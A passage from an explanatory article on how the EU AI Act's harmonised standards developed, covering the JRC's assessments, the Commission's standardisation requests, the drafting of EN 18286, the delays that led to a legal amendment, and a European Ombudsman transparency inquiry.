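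*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) is more favourable, finding that ISO/IEC 42001 contains essential elements for meeting the Act's articles on risk and quality management. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, so a company that already uses either can add it with little effort. But the paper also cites research showing that ISO/IEC 42001 does not directly address requirements specific to the EU. The two assessments are compatible, since a standard can be a good starting point without being sufficient.

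Some mismatch between the standards and the draft Act was probably unavoidable. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. An international committee could therefore cover the same subjects as the Act, but not give instructions for complying with it.

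The 2021 report's broad finding has held up better than its individual scores. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido et al., May 2023) also concluded that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements.

### Recommendations to the Commission

Nativi and De Nigris advised the Commission to follow the development of the standards they had identified and to work with the committees on improving them. They asked it to pay particular attention to five matters:

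- Definitions of AI. The draft of ISO/IEC 22989, on terminology, defined AI as methods or automated entities that build and apply a model. The proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more listed techniques.
- Vertical standards, possibly starting with priority areas.
- Ways to check compliance, together with specific requirements for risk and management systems.
- Whether technical documentation needed any standardisation, and how much.
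- Surveys and other preparatory work where no standard addressed a sub-requirement.

The researchers also recommended updating the study regularly. About 50 more AI standards were due by the end of 2023, and they expected some to join the essential group and help close the gaps.

Finally, Nativi and De Nigris recommended that the Commission analyse which supporting standards the others rely on, beginning with the core and essential standards, and create a digital tool to help developers navigate these links. If the tool covered several standards bodies, it could also show where their documents overlapped.

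## What happened to the standards after 2021

The JRC published three more studies of AI standards between January 2023 and October 2024. The January 2023 study examined the IEEE documents that Nativi and De Nigris had left for later. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that several of them contained highly relevant technical content and that some covered important gaps from earlier analyses.

In their May 2023 study, Soler Garrido and colleagues examined JTC 21's work plan and found that it already included European standards for many of the gaps left by international ones. They also suggested additions to the scope of those planned standards. The focus had shifted from finding existing standards that might fit the Act to deciding which new ones Europe should write.

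The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief by De Nigris and six others, recommends that the finished standards cover a product from first idea to monitoring after sale and work for systems built on general-purpose models. The existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, including generative AI.

The brief also gives more practical detail than the 2021 report. Record-keeping was the weakest area in 2021, and the brief suggests a minimum set of things to log, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. Each provider would add a logging plan for its own system, because no general standard could list every event worth recording.

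### Risk to whom?

The main problem the JRC found with international standards was their idea of risk. The standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

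A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications faces risks such as unpaid loans, fines and bad publicity, while the applicant's main risk is a wrongful refusal. The bank could carefully follow an organisational risk standard, conclude that a few wrongful refusals cost it very little, and do nothing about them. The Act requires the system's provider to address the harm to applicants even if those refusals cost the bank nothing.

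This casts doubt on some of the high scores from 2021. Three of the five documents that scored 0.83 on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894, 38507 and 42001) deal with how an organisation manages or governs AI. Yes-or-no scoring could give them credit for a passage on identifying risks, regardless of whose risks it covered.

The mismatch is less serious for other requirements. The Joint Research Centre thought a planned ISO/IEC taxonomy of AI transparency could be a solid foundation, and that European standards could build on ISO/IEC work on robustness. For cybersecurity, the ISO/IEC 27000 family could help protect the computer systems that AI runs on, but new standards would need to address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning.

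### The Commission's requests

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request on 22 May 2023, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/593*. That was five days after the JRC published its analysis of the work plan. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request with one that matches the adopted Act.

The 2025 request covers ten subjects, compared with eight requirements in the 2021 report. It splits accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity into three subjects and adds conformity assessment, the checks a system must pass before it goes on sale. It has no separate item for technical documentation.

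CEN and CENELEC may base their standards on ISO or IEC documents, but only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The definitions, objectives and obligations must be consistent with the law. The request also repeats the Act's definition of risk, so CEN and CENELEC cannot simply copy a standard built around an organisation's objectives.

Committees must include an annex in each harmonised standard that links its clauses to the Act and identifies any relevant requirements it does not cover. The Commission can check these links before it cites the standard. For the 2021 report, Nativi and De Nigris had to work out such links themselves from drafts.

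### Did the 2021 report influence JTC 21?

The report had opportunities to influence the standards. It was meant to feed into a European road map, and Nativi and De Nigris thank a working group that coordinated between the Commission and CEN-CENELEC for its "continuous collaboration and discussion". The standards bodies also commented on the report, so they could also have influenced it.

Tatjana Evas and Salvatore Scalzo, who advised on the legal requirements for the 2021 report, and Josep Soler Garrido, who commented on its text, co-wrote the May 2023 analysis. The JRC also helped the Commission monitor JTC 21's work, and CEN and CENELEC recognised JRC representatives as institutional stakeholders.

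Documented use of the 2021 report is harder to find. The June 2025 request cites no JRC study. The 2024 brief lists five references, including the May 2023 analysis, but omits the 2021 report, even though De Nigris worked on both the brief and the report.

The request and the 2021 report cover similar subjects because both follow the articles of the same law, so the overlap is little evidence that the report influenced the request. The treatment of technical documentation seems more suggestive, since Nativi and De Nigris had doubted that it needed a standard and the Commission did not request a separate one. But the Commission could have decided this without the report, because their reason was that the proposal already specified the contents of the file, which anyone drafting a request would have known.

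The 2021 report may well have informed early discussions, but there is no documentary evidence that it shaped JTC 21's priorities. On quality management, the committee moved away from the standard that the report had ranked highest.

### From ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286

The European Commission assessed whether the published version of ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. It judged the standard unsuitable because the standard has a fundamentally different understanding of risk and a different overall objective. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its use or development of AI in line with its own aims, whereas the system that Article 17 requires must ensure that the provider complies with the Act.

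JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, whose title ends "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The convenor of the responsible working group is from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small companies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard contains requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

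The JRC had suggested that a new quality management standard could refer to relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 while still focusing on the risks in the Act. A company that already uses the international standard may therefore be able to reuse some of its procedures.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication on 24 July. The tracker dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

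EN 18286 is meant to support compliance with Article 17, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A quality management system has to touch on all of these, but the standard is not meant to support compliance with the separate articles on those subjects.

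According to the recitals of the 2025 request, the presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, which do not cover quality management. The Commission still considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, the quality management article, so it evidently thinks a standard can provide one there too.

### The six core standards

All six core standards from the 2021 report reached publication. None became the Act's main standard for the requirement it had scored well on.

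| Core standard | Published | Role in relation to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | 2022 | Can help measure accuracy, but only for classification |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | 2023 | No separate item in the Commission's request; EN 18286 includes life cycle control |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance only; JTC 21 is writing its own risk management standard |
| ISO/IEC 24027 | 2021 | Background on bias, in a technical report |
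| ISO/IEC 38507 | 2022 | Guidance for boards; no separate item in the request |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Ruled unsuitable for Article 17; JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for that purpose |

CEN and CENELEC adopted at least two of the standards as European documents, ISO/IEC 24027 in 2023 and ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024. Adoption did not give either one legal effect under the Act. The Joint Research Centre points out that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot provide a presumption of conformity, which excludes ISO/IEC 23894 and 38507, however well their subjects match the law.

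The international standards still have a supporting role. By late 2024 JTC 21 had listed 37 standardisation activities related to the Act, including adopted international standards. The JRC expected a smaller group of standards, mostly written in Europe, to contain most of the general requirements and refer to other documents for detail. For example, a harmonised standard on accuracy could set out how a provider should choose a suitable measure and refer to ISO/IEC 4213 for the calculation.

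### The three gaps

Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC must cover every element of the relevant articles. This should include the three subjects missing in 2021, although the request does not single any of them out.

The data governance standards must cover all of Article 10, including its rule that only the requirements for testing data apply to high-risk systems built without training a model. Full coverage would close the gap for these systems.

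The Commission wants other standards, particularly the quality management standard, EN 18286, to cover Article 11 on technical documentation in full. EN 18286 deals with documentation and is the natural place for any rule about keeping a single file.

The 2021 proposal would have required providers to consider whether children were likely to access a system or be affected by it. The adopted Act refers instead to a likely adverse impact on people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The standardisation request requires complete coverage of the article containing this provision but never mentions children. JTC 21 has relevant expertise because the children's rights organisation 5Rights takes part in its work. Whether the standards address children depends on the risk management standard, which was unfinished when EN 18286 came out.

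The request is more explicit about systems that keep learning after sale, the subject missing from the 2021 table of matches. The committees must include the specific risks of such systems. The request is less clear about vertical standards. It announces specific rules for human oversight and accuracy, but the section on oversight contains none. The mention of oversight rules is probably left over from the earlier version. The section on accuracy does call for measures suited to particular kinds of system, where justified.

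### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly behind schedule. The Joint Research Centre attributed the delays partly to difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope. For example, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) lists a technical report on conformity assessment as due on 14 December 2023 and completed on 18 December 2024.

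The 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the European Commission adopted it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards. According to the Commission, the main problems were the drafts' level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. These problems are hard to fix in a few weeks, and the committees missed the deadline.

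CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. A draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final formal vote. JTC 21 would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first editions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

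EN 18286 was the first standard for the Act to be published. CEN-CENELEC afterwards still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come. iTeh Standards' *M/613* lists six standards under the amended request, some of them drafts. JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how its standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that the guide will not give a presumption of conformity.

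The EU responded to the delays by changing the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission first proposed applying the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. The Council of the European Union (2026) cited "the delayed preparation of standards" in the recitals to the amendment, which became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026.

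The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Nativi and De Nigris expected a standard to take about three years. EN 18286 took three years and seven weeks from the first request to adoption, so their estimate was nearly right for the fastest standard. Under the original timetable, it would still have been late, because although CEN and CENELEC adopted it three weeks before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, it took legal effect ten weeks after the duties were due.

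The other standards are taking longer. Adopting international texts was meant to save time, but the JRC and the Commission found that the most important ones did not match the Act closely enough, so JTC 21 had to write much of the core material itself. The Commission has since proposed changes to the whole European standardisation system to make it faster and give smaller companies better representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

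### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The delays increased pressure to work quickly, while critics wanted a more open process. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

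The Commission replied in February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, but the Commission maintained that CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, were responsible for the drafting and the technical content.

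The main legal dispute was over public access. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

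The Commission also said it held no documents showing the experts' employers or clients. CEN-CENELEC's online platform identifies only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Several Commission officials can log in to it and read JTC 21's folders, so they can see much more of the process than the public can, but they cannot easily tell whose interests an expert represents.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This does not settle the complaint, because independent experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a head count does not show who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting. The Commission also argued that industry's central role was reasonable because the work needs technical expertise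 and companies are the main users of the standards.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with a meaningful review of the standards before approval. It also notes the Commission's efforts to involve civil society more.

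Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and she made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Most of the Act's standards are still unfinished, so the Commission has time to apply the suggestions before the high-risk rules take effect.
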